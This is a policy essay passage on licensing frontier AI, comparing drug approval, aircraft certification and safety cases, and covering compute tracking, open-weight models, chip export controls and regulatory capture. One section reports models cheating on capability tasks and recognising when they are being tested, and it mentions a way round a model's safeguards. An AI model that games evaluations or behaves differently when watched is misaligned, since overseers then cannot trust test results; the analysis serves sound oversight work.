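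AI models are hard to license because they can change after approval. A customer can train a model further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning, or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Either change could make it more dangerous. If every change needs fresh approval, the regulator will have far too many applications, but if none does, it may have approved something that nobody uses any more. These changes also make evidence hard to combine. Doctors can add up the side effects of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, whereas a report about one version of a model may be of little use in judging the next.

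A failed drug also mostly goes unused, but an unreleased model is still worth stealing. Carpenter and Ezell, like Smith, therefore consider requiring permission for large training runs or data centres.

They are most doubtful about measuring the risk. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have decades of data on how often this happens and what follows. For AI, examiners may be able to list possible disasters but not say how likely they are, and the list may be incomplete. People tend to assume that the worst thing in their records is the worst that can happen. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests on the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but the tests didn't include a bad enough fall in house prices. Red teamers, who attack an AI model to find its weaknesses, are similarly limited to the attacks they can think of.

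A regulator also cannot assume that companies will do the tests it orders. The FDA required 85 follow-up studies for drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later companies had completed only 26. Banks are easier to watch, partly because government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, far more than any AI regulator has.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, though they don't conclude that it is impossible. They see two main obstacles. Governments may be unable to enforce strict testing and restrictions, and there are no well-established signs of catastrophic risk to test for.

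### What they would keep

The FDA didn't start with a veto over new drugs either. Under a 1906 law, the federal government could act against bad medicines only after they were on sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The drug killed more than 100 people, as Salvador recounts, and in 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. It didn't require proof that a drug worked until 1962. Pharmacologists and statisticians developed better trials over the same decades, so the agency became better able to use its powers as they grew.

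Carpenter and Ezell want AI regulators to learn in the same way. Regulators could use registration and reporting rules to learn how to define a model and oversee its development. Incident reports could reveal which harms occur, although experience with medicines suggests that a good reporting system takes years to build. Researchers could also look for early signs of danger that are easier to measure than the danger itself. Drug regulators do this when they approve a cancer treatment because it shrinks tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer.

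They also think countries can learn from each other. European drug regulators once demanded less evidence than the FDA, but they later moved towards the American standard. Many people had expected companies to push standards down towards the weaker European system.

The paper acknowledges an obvious weakness in this gradual approach. Congress could strengthen drug law after a disaster because the country had survived it. If the first serious AI accident did lasting damage to the whole world, it might be too late to apply the lesson. The history is therefore a good guide to harms that begin small, such as fraud or minor break-ins, but not to the catastrophes that prompted proposals to license frontier AI.

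### Certifying a model like an aircraft

Salvador is more optimistic and bases his scheme on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft designs. A developer that planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to pass a series of checks, or gates, overseen by a federal AI agency.

Before training, a developer would submit the model's design, a timetable, and its safety and security measures. It would also have to forecast the model's capabilities at several points during training. Developers save intermediate versions of a model, known as checkpoints, which they can test against the forecast. If the model was much more capable than expected, the agency could demand better security or stop the training run.

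The developer's forecast of its model's capabilities is the most useful idea in the scheme, because it tests the developer's understanding as well as the model. A company that overestimates the model has to pay for security it doesn't need, while one that underestimates it risks a pause. But researchers are better at predicting a model's average performance than the sudden appearance of a particular skill. A developer could also ask for such a wide margin of error that almost any result would fit.

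During training, the agency and the developer would agree on a list of requirements and on an experiment to test each one. Salvador says each requirement should be specific and testable, and that together they should cover every important danger. Aviation rules, for example, require an airliner's emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The agency would add special conditions for unusual designs, as the FAA did 32 times for the Airbus A380. After training, the developer would run the agreed experiments, and the agency would decide where and how it could use the model.

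This works well for aircraft because engineers know most of the ways an aircraft can fail. Salvador accepts that AI is different and grades 12 possible problems as "shallow", "deep" or, where nobody can yet tell, "blurry". He considers secret training a shallow problem. The deep ones include writing a complete list of requirements, proving that a model meets them, the declining value of the compute threshold, and the possibility that a company secretly uses a model internally before approval.

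The main evidence for the scheme is the safety record of American airlines, which had only two deaths between 2010 and 2022 by the count Salvador cites. That count leaves out the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a design the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. Salvador does discuss Boeing's dealings with the agency, as a warning that an applicant may hide what it knows. Even a mature regulator with detailed rules depends heavily on what the manufacturer tells it.

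### Making the developer argue the case

If nobody can write a complete list of tests, the authority can ask the developer to explain why its model is safe. Operators of nuclear plants and railways already do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts: what the case covers, what counts as safe enough, why the system meets that standard, and what evidence supports each step. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

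Their illustrative limit is a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody could confirm this by observation, because by the rule of three used earlier for medical complications, it would take 30 million years of operation without such an event to rule out a higher rate. The developer therefore has to break the claim that its model meets the limit into smaller claims that people can test, for example that the model can't complete certain steps in making a weapon.

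Arguments that rely on what a model can't do are the easiest to make and the first to stop working. Once a model has the capability, the developer has to show that safeguards will contain it, that the model can be trusted not to misuse it, or that other trustworthy AI systems have checked it. Buhl and colleagues say that none of these arguments yet rests on well-established methods.

Proponents think safety cases suit frontier AI for now because experts don't agree on detailed rules, developers know much more than regulators, and the few companies involved can afford the work. There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners in other industries believe in them. Critics say they can create false confidence, since a long and technical document may look thorough but rest on a weak assumption. The value of a safety case depends on the skill of its reviewers,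 so an agency can't use one to make up for a shortage of experts.

| Method | Works best when | Trouble with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after trials, as for medicines | The product stays the same and harms show up in large samples | Models change, and the worst harms have no track record |
| Certification against a list, as for aircraft | Engineers know the main ways it can fail | The list may be incomplete |
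| Safety case | Developers know most, and reviewers can find flaws in their argument | Weak methods for showing that a capable model is safe |

### When the model can recognise the test

All three methods rely on tests, and test results can be uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. METR did not regard the results as robust.

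The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If a law put models above 100 hours in a stricter tier, how cheating was scored would determine which rules applied. Neither extreme is clearly right, because a model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to do it honestly. A medical board that caught a candidate with hidden notes would care more about the notes than about the correct mark, and an AI examiner should probably treat cheating as a safety finding in itself.

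Models can also sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from both tests and real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Given one of each, the best model would have correctly identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this had become more common.

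A good test result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests, because it may behave differently in them. Suppose a model behaves well in all 3,000 tests. Its true rate of bad behaviour is then probably below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If it recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in those for that reason, only 300 tests are informative and the limit rises to 1%. If the same was true of all the tests, they provide no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The examiner usually won't know which of these cases applies.

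Car regulators have faced a deliberate version of this problem. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators found out in 2015, after an employee ignored instructions and told them. An AI model could behave differently under testing without anyone at the company having planned it, so there may be no employee who knows about it. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect safety cases to rely more on studying a model's internal workings, although researchers can't yet do this reliably.

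### Permission in stages

Supporters of licensing can reply that no examination is perfect, and that medicine makes up for this with supervised practice. An AI authority could do the same by first letting a small group use a model, then widening access in stages, each only if the previous one went well.

Releasing a model in stages works well for catching common failures. Suppose 1,000 approved users each give a new model 100 tasks, or 100,000 in all. If it fails dangerously once in 10,000 tasks, the authority should expect about ten failures and will almost certainly see at least one. The developer can then withdraw the model before millions of people have it.

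Incident reporting extends this beyond the first group. Reports of failures and near misses from several companies would help an authority notice a pattern in incidents that each company had dismissed as one-offs. As with office surgery, the authority would also need to know the total number of uses.

The embedded evaluators that Amodei has proposed would help with the earlier stages. Because they work inside the company, they can see failed experiments, disagreements among staff and how a model behaves in everyday work, where there are fewer signs of a test. But evaluators may come to identify with their colleagues, and they can only report what they understand.

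None of this finds rare failures in time. If the model in the example failed once in ten million tasks, the first group would have only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. After a full release with a billion tasks a day, the model would fail about 100 times a day. That might be tolerable if each failure wasted an hour of someone's work, but not if one could start an epidemic. For a danger like that, a clean record in the early stages is weak evidence of safety, so the authority has to decide on the strength of the developer's argument. Buhl and colleagues accept that if nobody can make a convincing argument, the developer should not deploy the system.

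## Who would escape an AI licence and who would profit from it

A licensing authority can examine only the developers who apply. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that people who mean to do harm would never apply, and that the companies that did apply would gain protection from competitors.

### The argument from 2023

They began with enforcement. A malicious developer can ignore the law and train a model anyway, so the state would have to watch data centres, and more of them as training got cheaper. Training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over 60 days. At the cloud prices they cited, that training would have cost between $0.8 million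 and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a price near the bottom of the range. Thousands of companies could afford even the higher amount. They concluded that a licence for the most powerful models would therefore gain a few years at most.

They also expected licensing to leave fewer companies in control of AI. Thousands of apps might then share one model's security flaws, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software might be rejected everywhere. A handful of companies would influence what people say to chatbots and hear from them. Those companies could also dismiss critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

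The premise that costs are falling looks stronger now. A 44-fold fall over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year, and the central estimate for language models is closer to threefold a year. But companies keep spending more on their best models, so only a few developers have stayed at the frontier, while older capabilities spread.

The premise about know-how has weakened a little. In 2023 several groups published their entire code and training methods. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, examined 16 notable open releases in 2026 and found that none included a complete data recipe, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Someone who downloads one of these models can run and change it, but might not be able to make another.

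Much of the concentration in AI has happened without a licence. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that closed providers still took 96% of the revenue from models there between May and September of that year. A licence could entrench those companies, though repealing it wouldn't remove them.

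### What gives a training run away

Few companies make the specialised chips that a frontier training run needs, so an authority could in principle track the chips from the factory to the data centre. The data centre needs a large power connection and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. A developer that rents chips also leaves a record of contracts and payments with a cloud company. That company can tell that a customer has kept thousands of linked chips busy for two months, even if it can't tell what they are computing.

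Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days would then need roughly 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts, enough electricity for tens of thousands of homes. Stretching the run over a year would cut that to about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, which is still hard to hide, and would delay the model by nine months.

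If the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of three each year, the picture changes quickly.

| Years from now | Compute needed | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,600 | 5 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 400 | 0.6 megawatts |

After four years the run would need about as many chips as Falcon did, and an inspector could hardly distinguish it from the ordinary work of universities and start-ups. So "a few years" seems about right for how long runs at any fixed capability stay visible, and better chips would shorten that time. The newest and largest runs stay visible as long as developers need more and more compute for them.

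Many dangerous projects wouldn't need a large training run. Fine-tuning a published model takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, also saves compute, though the owner of the better model may notice the large number of questions.

In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, compared unlicensed AI to pirate radio. The FCC sends out vehicles with direction-finding equipment to look for illegal stations. One that it shut down consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Someone running a downloaded model would, if anything, be harder to find, because they need not transmit anything, whereas a pirate station has to broadcast. An unlicensed company selling access to a model would be much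 easier to catch, because it has to find customers.

### Copies that nobody can take back

Police can seize a gun, and hospitals stop letting a surgeon operate when the General Medical Council strikes her off. But people who have downloaded an open-weight model keep their copies, whatever happens to its developer. Hugging Face alone has 13 million users and 2.5 million public models, according to Tech.eu.

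Governments have more control over closed models than open-weight ones. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that any foreign national would need an export licence to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. No government could switch off Kimi K3 for everyone, because it is a Chinese open-weight model that anyone with enough disk space can store.

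Large open models are much harder to run than to store. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, but Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Most of its users therefore have to go through a hosting company, and a government could forbid hosting companies to offer the model. Such a ban would work for the largest open models but not for small ones. On one index, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader, so for now the models that are hardest to control are also considerably less capable.

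Pulling open models out of circulation would also take them away from people defending against attacks. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which relays an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that when Hugging Face came under attack, safeguards on closed frontier models blocked its requests for help. It defended itself instead with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. A licence that removed GLM would have left Hugging Face worse off. Vetting defenders would solve part of this problem, provided they apply before they are attacked.

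### What a delay of four months buys

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, writing for Epoch AI in May 2026, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months.

Mozilla estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones, which would bring them level in a little over a year if both rates held. Later evidence doesn't support that projection. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*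 reported that the general gap could grow to nine months. But on 3 December Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the new Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. The estimate depends a lot on the benchmark. Four months is a reasonable middle figure for general ability but too short for hacking.

Suppose a closed model with a dangerous new capability is ready today, and an authority holds it back while examining it. The public's gain from the delay depends on how open developers catch up. If they work independently, they will match the model four months from now whatever the authority does. If they need to learn from the finished model, they will match it four months after its release.

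| Length of the review | Open match if developers work alone | Open match if they learn from the released model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | After 4 months | After 6 months |
| 4 months | After 4 months | After 8 months |
| 12 months | After 4 months | After 16 months |

The truth probably lies between the two columns. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, though several of those developers deny it. If the belief is correct, holding back a closed model also delays its imitators, so a licence achieves more than sceptics think.

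Either way, the extra time only helps if someone uses it to prepare defences. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to selected organisations so that they could strengthen their defences before others had similar hacking tools. Four months is long enough to fix a lot of software, but much too short to develop and stockpile a new vaccine.

A four-month review would also use up the closed developer's entire lead. By the time it could sell its model, customers might be able to download an equally good one and remove its safeguards. The licence would then push some customers towards developers it doesn't cover. A one-month review would use up only a quarter of the lead, which the developer could probably bear. The review therefore has to be quick if the licence covers only closed models. If it covers open models as well, it has to be enforceable against the developers who make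 them.

### Developers abroad

Most of those developers are Chinese. An American licensing requirement wouldn't bind a company in Beijing, but the company may need American chips. The United States already requires licences to export the best ones.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would make those licences much stricter. It covers chips going to companies located or headquartered in China, Russia and other "countries of concern". Like a firearms law, it uses technical limits to sort the chips into tiers. Officials could license the lower tier case by case, after giving two congressional committees 30 days to review each application. They would have to refuse every application for the upper tier. The bill also rules out general licences, which would approve a whole category of sales at once. Trusted American companies could send chips to most other countries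 without a licence if they kept control of the chips, checked their customers and passed a yearly audit or attestation.

The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act borrows its review from the one Congress uses for major arms sales, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). By early December congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act and two other measures into the annual defence bill, but none was yet law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the Act would now block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The other two measures are the Match Act, which restricts chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to carry a location tracker or another way of keeping count of them.

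Narayanan and Kapoor thought that monitoring the world's computing would take extraordinary powers. Recent events weaken this part of their case most. The chip industry had called tracking chips untested and possibly infeasible. Then Nvidia announced that firms outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install software that can report the chips' location. Governments are building the surveillance for trade and defence, and an AI licensing authority could use it.

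A Chinese developer can also rent chips that never enter China. In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) says the White House added its own provisions on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act. The restrictions seem to be hurting Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu has postponed releases for lack of chips, while chips sit idle in data centres elsewhere in Asia.

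Opponents say export controls create competitors. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He sees the same thing happening with chips, since Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year before. The satellite example is a fair warning, but the Huawei figures are weaker evidence because they don't measure how powerful the chips are, and because China had reasons to build its own chip industry whatever Washington did.

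Chip licences also have a different purpose from the licences that people propose for frontier AI. Officials check where a chip is going and whether it might help a foreign army. The licences can delay a foreign developer, but they don't require it to show that it trains its models safely.

A government can make such a test a condition of entering its market, as the European Union does with some of its AI rules. This works on companies that want to sell something, but less well on free downloads, so the government has to act against the businesses that use the model. In July 2026 the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Within days 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models, according to @IT. They had a lot to lose, because Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter had risen from 4.5% at the start of 2025 to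 63% by that month. Among developers, the American companies that sell closed models would gain most from a ban.

### The golden ticket

Licences tend to benefit those who already hold them. Suppose an application costs $20 million in tests, security and lawyers. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the application, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. In medicine and other occupations, stricter licensing has often raised prices or kept people out. North Carolina's dentists used their licensing board to drive off cheaper competitors.

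Large developers also know more than anyone else about what the authority has to judge. An agency writing a test for dangerous biology would ask their scientists for advice, hire a few of them and lose other scientists to better-paid jobs at the same companies. Big companies are good at paperwork too. The blog thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy. If examiners mostly read documents, they could pass a careless company that has good lawyers and fail a careful one that doesn't.

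Wheeler's objection comes from his experience with the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. The FCC once expected broadcasters to provide diverse voices and fair coverage in return for their licences, but the industry persuaded it to weaken or drop many of those duties. In his view, licences meant to protect the public ended up protecting the companies that held them. He concluded in a piece published by Brookings that AI licences would be the same sort of "golden ticket".

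Radio licences are valuable largely because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so the FCC has to turn away even applicants who would behave well. An AI authority could license everyone who passed, so it needn't create a monopoly, and Wheeler himself points out that algorithms aren't scarce the way airwaves are. His argument is stronger about what happens after licences are issued, when the holders have both the money and the motive to get their licence conditions weakened.

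He would keep the new agency and the safety standards but apply the standards to everyone, whatever the size of their model. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that had to meet FCC limits on radio interference. This approach suits fraud or discrimination, where officials can judge a product's effects, better than it suits a rare catastrophe. Engineers can measure a toy's radio signal, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether an AI model will help to start an epidemic.

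Legislators could exempt small companies, as California exempts them from its heaviest duties, but that would also exempt any dangerous model a start-up built. A safer approach would be to excuse small developers from the fees and most of the paperwork, test their models at public expense, and hold those models to the same safety limit as everyone else's.

Independence also depends on where an authority gets its money. Newsmax reports that President Trump tied approval of some Nvidia chip sales to China to a 25% fee. A government that earns money from each sale it approves has a reason unrelated to safety to approve it. Congress could instead fund an AI authority from taxes, or from a levy that stays the same whether or not a company gets its licence. It could also pay examiners well and make them wait before joining a company they have examined. The authority would still depend on developers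 for information, so it would need some scientists who could run their own tests.

### What the laboratories ask for

When Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, many people suspected that OpenAI wanted protection from competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor called the lobbying itself a form of regulatory capture. Altman later opposed requiring government approval before release, which complicates that charge. He may never have wanted such protection, or he may have stopped expecting a strict licence to provide it. A company's motives are hard to establish, so it is more useful to look at who would gain from each clause it proposes.

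Anthropic is now the main laboratory asking for the government to have power over model releases. By October 2026 it was circulating a draft bill among members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying Politico and Reuters, gives the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model.

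Unlike a licensing system, which requires the applicant to persuade the authority that a model is safe, this bill would require officials to persuade a judge that a disaster was close. That requirement protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it would also protect a dangerous model whose faults nobody could yet prove.

Developers could also pay the outside evaluators who examine them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who hopes for more work may still go easy on a client, so it would be better for the authority to choose the evaluator and the developer only to pay.

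The draft would also override some state laws, including some of California's. A month later Amodei wrote, in a passage that thezvi quotes with approval, that federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. The two positions are compatible only if the draft overrides very little. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought the draft was fairly reasonable and more than other leading laboratories had done, but weaker than a competing House bill. On this evidence, Anthropic is asking for real restrictions that it could easily accept.

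### Permission as a political weapon

Some critics worry more about the government than about the companies. The Blaze's *Bern notice*, an opinion piece on the Sanders and Casar bill, warns that officials who decide which models may exist could favour well-connected companies or their own political causes. It argues for leaving more to the states because capturing one state's regulator does less damage than capturing a national one. But people everywhere can use a model that one lenient state allows, so dividing power this way also weakens protection. The bill does give officials wide discretion. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the head of the new department could decide what counts as "advanced" AI and change the definition over time.

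The US government's June order to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 shows what can go wrong. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had heard of a way round the model's safeguards, and said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June after talks with the company.

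Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't have to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had assessed the risk itself. He also said companies now knew his agency had tools to use against those that didn't follow the president's officially voluntary process for sharing new models.

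The government and Anthropic were already on bad terms. In March the Defense Secretary had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually keeps for companies with links to foreign adversaries. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that a federal judge later suspended the label. This does not prove that the June order was political, but outsiders could not have told a political order from an honest one, because either would have come in a private letter with the reasons left out.

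This all happened without an AI licensing law. Officials used export powers that Congress had written for other purposes, so the government can stop a model even if lawmakers refuse to create a licence. A good statute could leave officials with less discretion than they have now.

Such a statute would need published criteria. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that a federal centre already tests frontier models, but no public standard connects its findings to any restriction. He describes two standards the government could adopt. The first would restrict a model only if it gave adversaries something they couldn't get elsewhere, and the second would restrict any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic's defence in June would succeed only under the first. That standard avoids pointless bans, but it requires officials to know what every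 other model in the world can do. The second is easier to apply but could cover nearly everything at the frontier. Publishing either standard would be better than leaving developers to guess which models will be restricted.

A developer refused a licence also needs written reasons and a quick appeal. In England, a gun owner who loses a certificate can have the Crown Court rehear the whole case, and an AI developer could have the same right before judges cleared to see secret evidence. Speed matters more for AI than for guns because if an appeal takes six months and open models are four months behind, they may catch up before the developer wins, leaving it with nothing to sell.

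### A few companies to watch

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI development being concentrated in a few companies, but that concentration would make an inspector's job easier. About 470,000 people hold gun certificates in England and Wales. A hundred inspectors would have 4,700 holders each, but if they were overseeing ten frontier AI developers instead, ten of them could work in each company.

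An authority finds it harder to refuse a licence when there are so few applicants. If the police turn down a deer stalker, they upset one person, but when Anthropic shut down Fable 5, by its own account it had to withdraw the model from hundreds of millions of people. The order was lifted in less than three weeks. An authority is more likely to hold firm if it can impose something short of a complete shutdown. The June dispute ended that way for Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models, which Anthropic restored only to a vetted group of American organisations.
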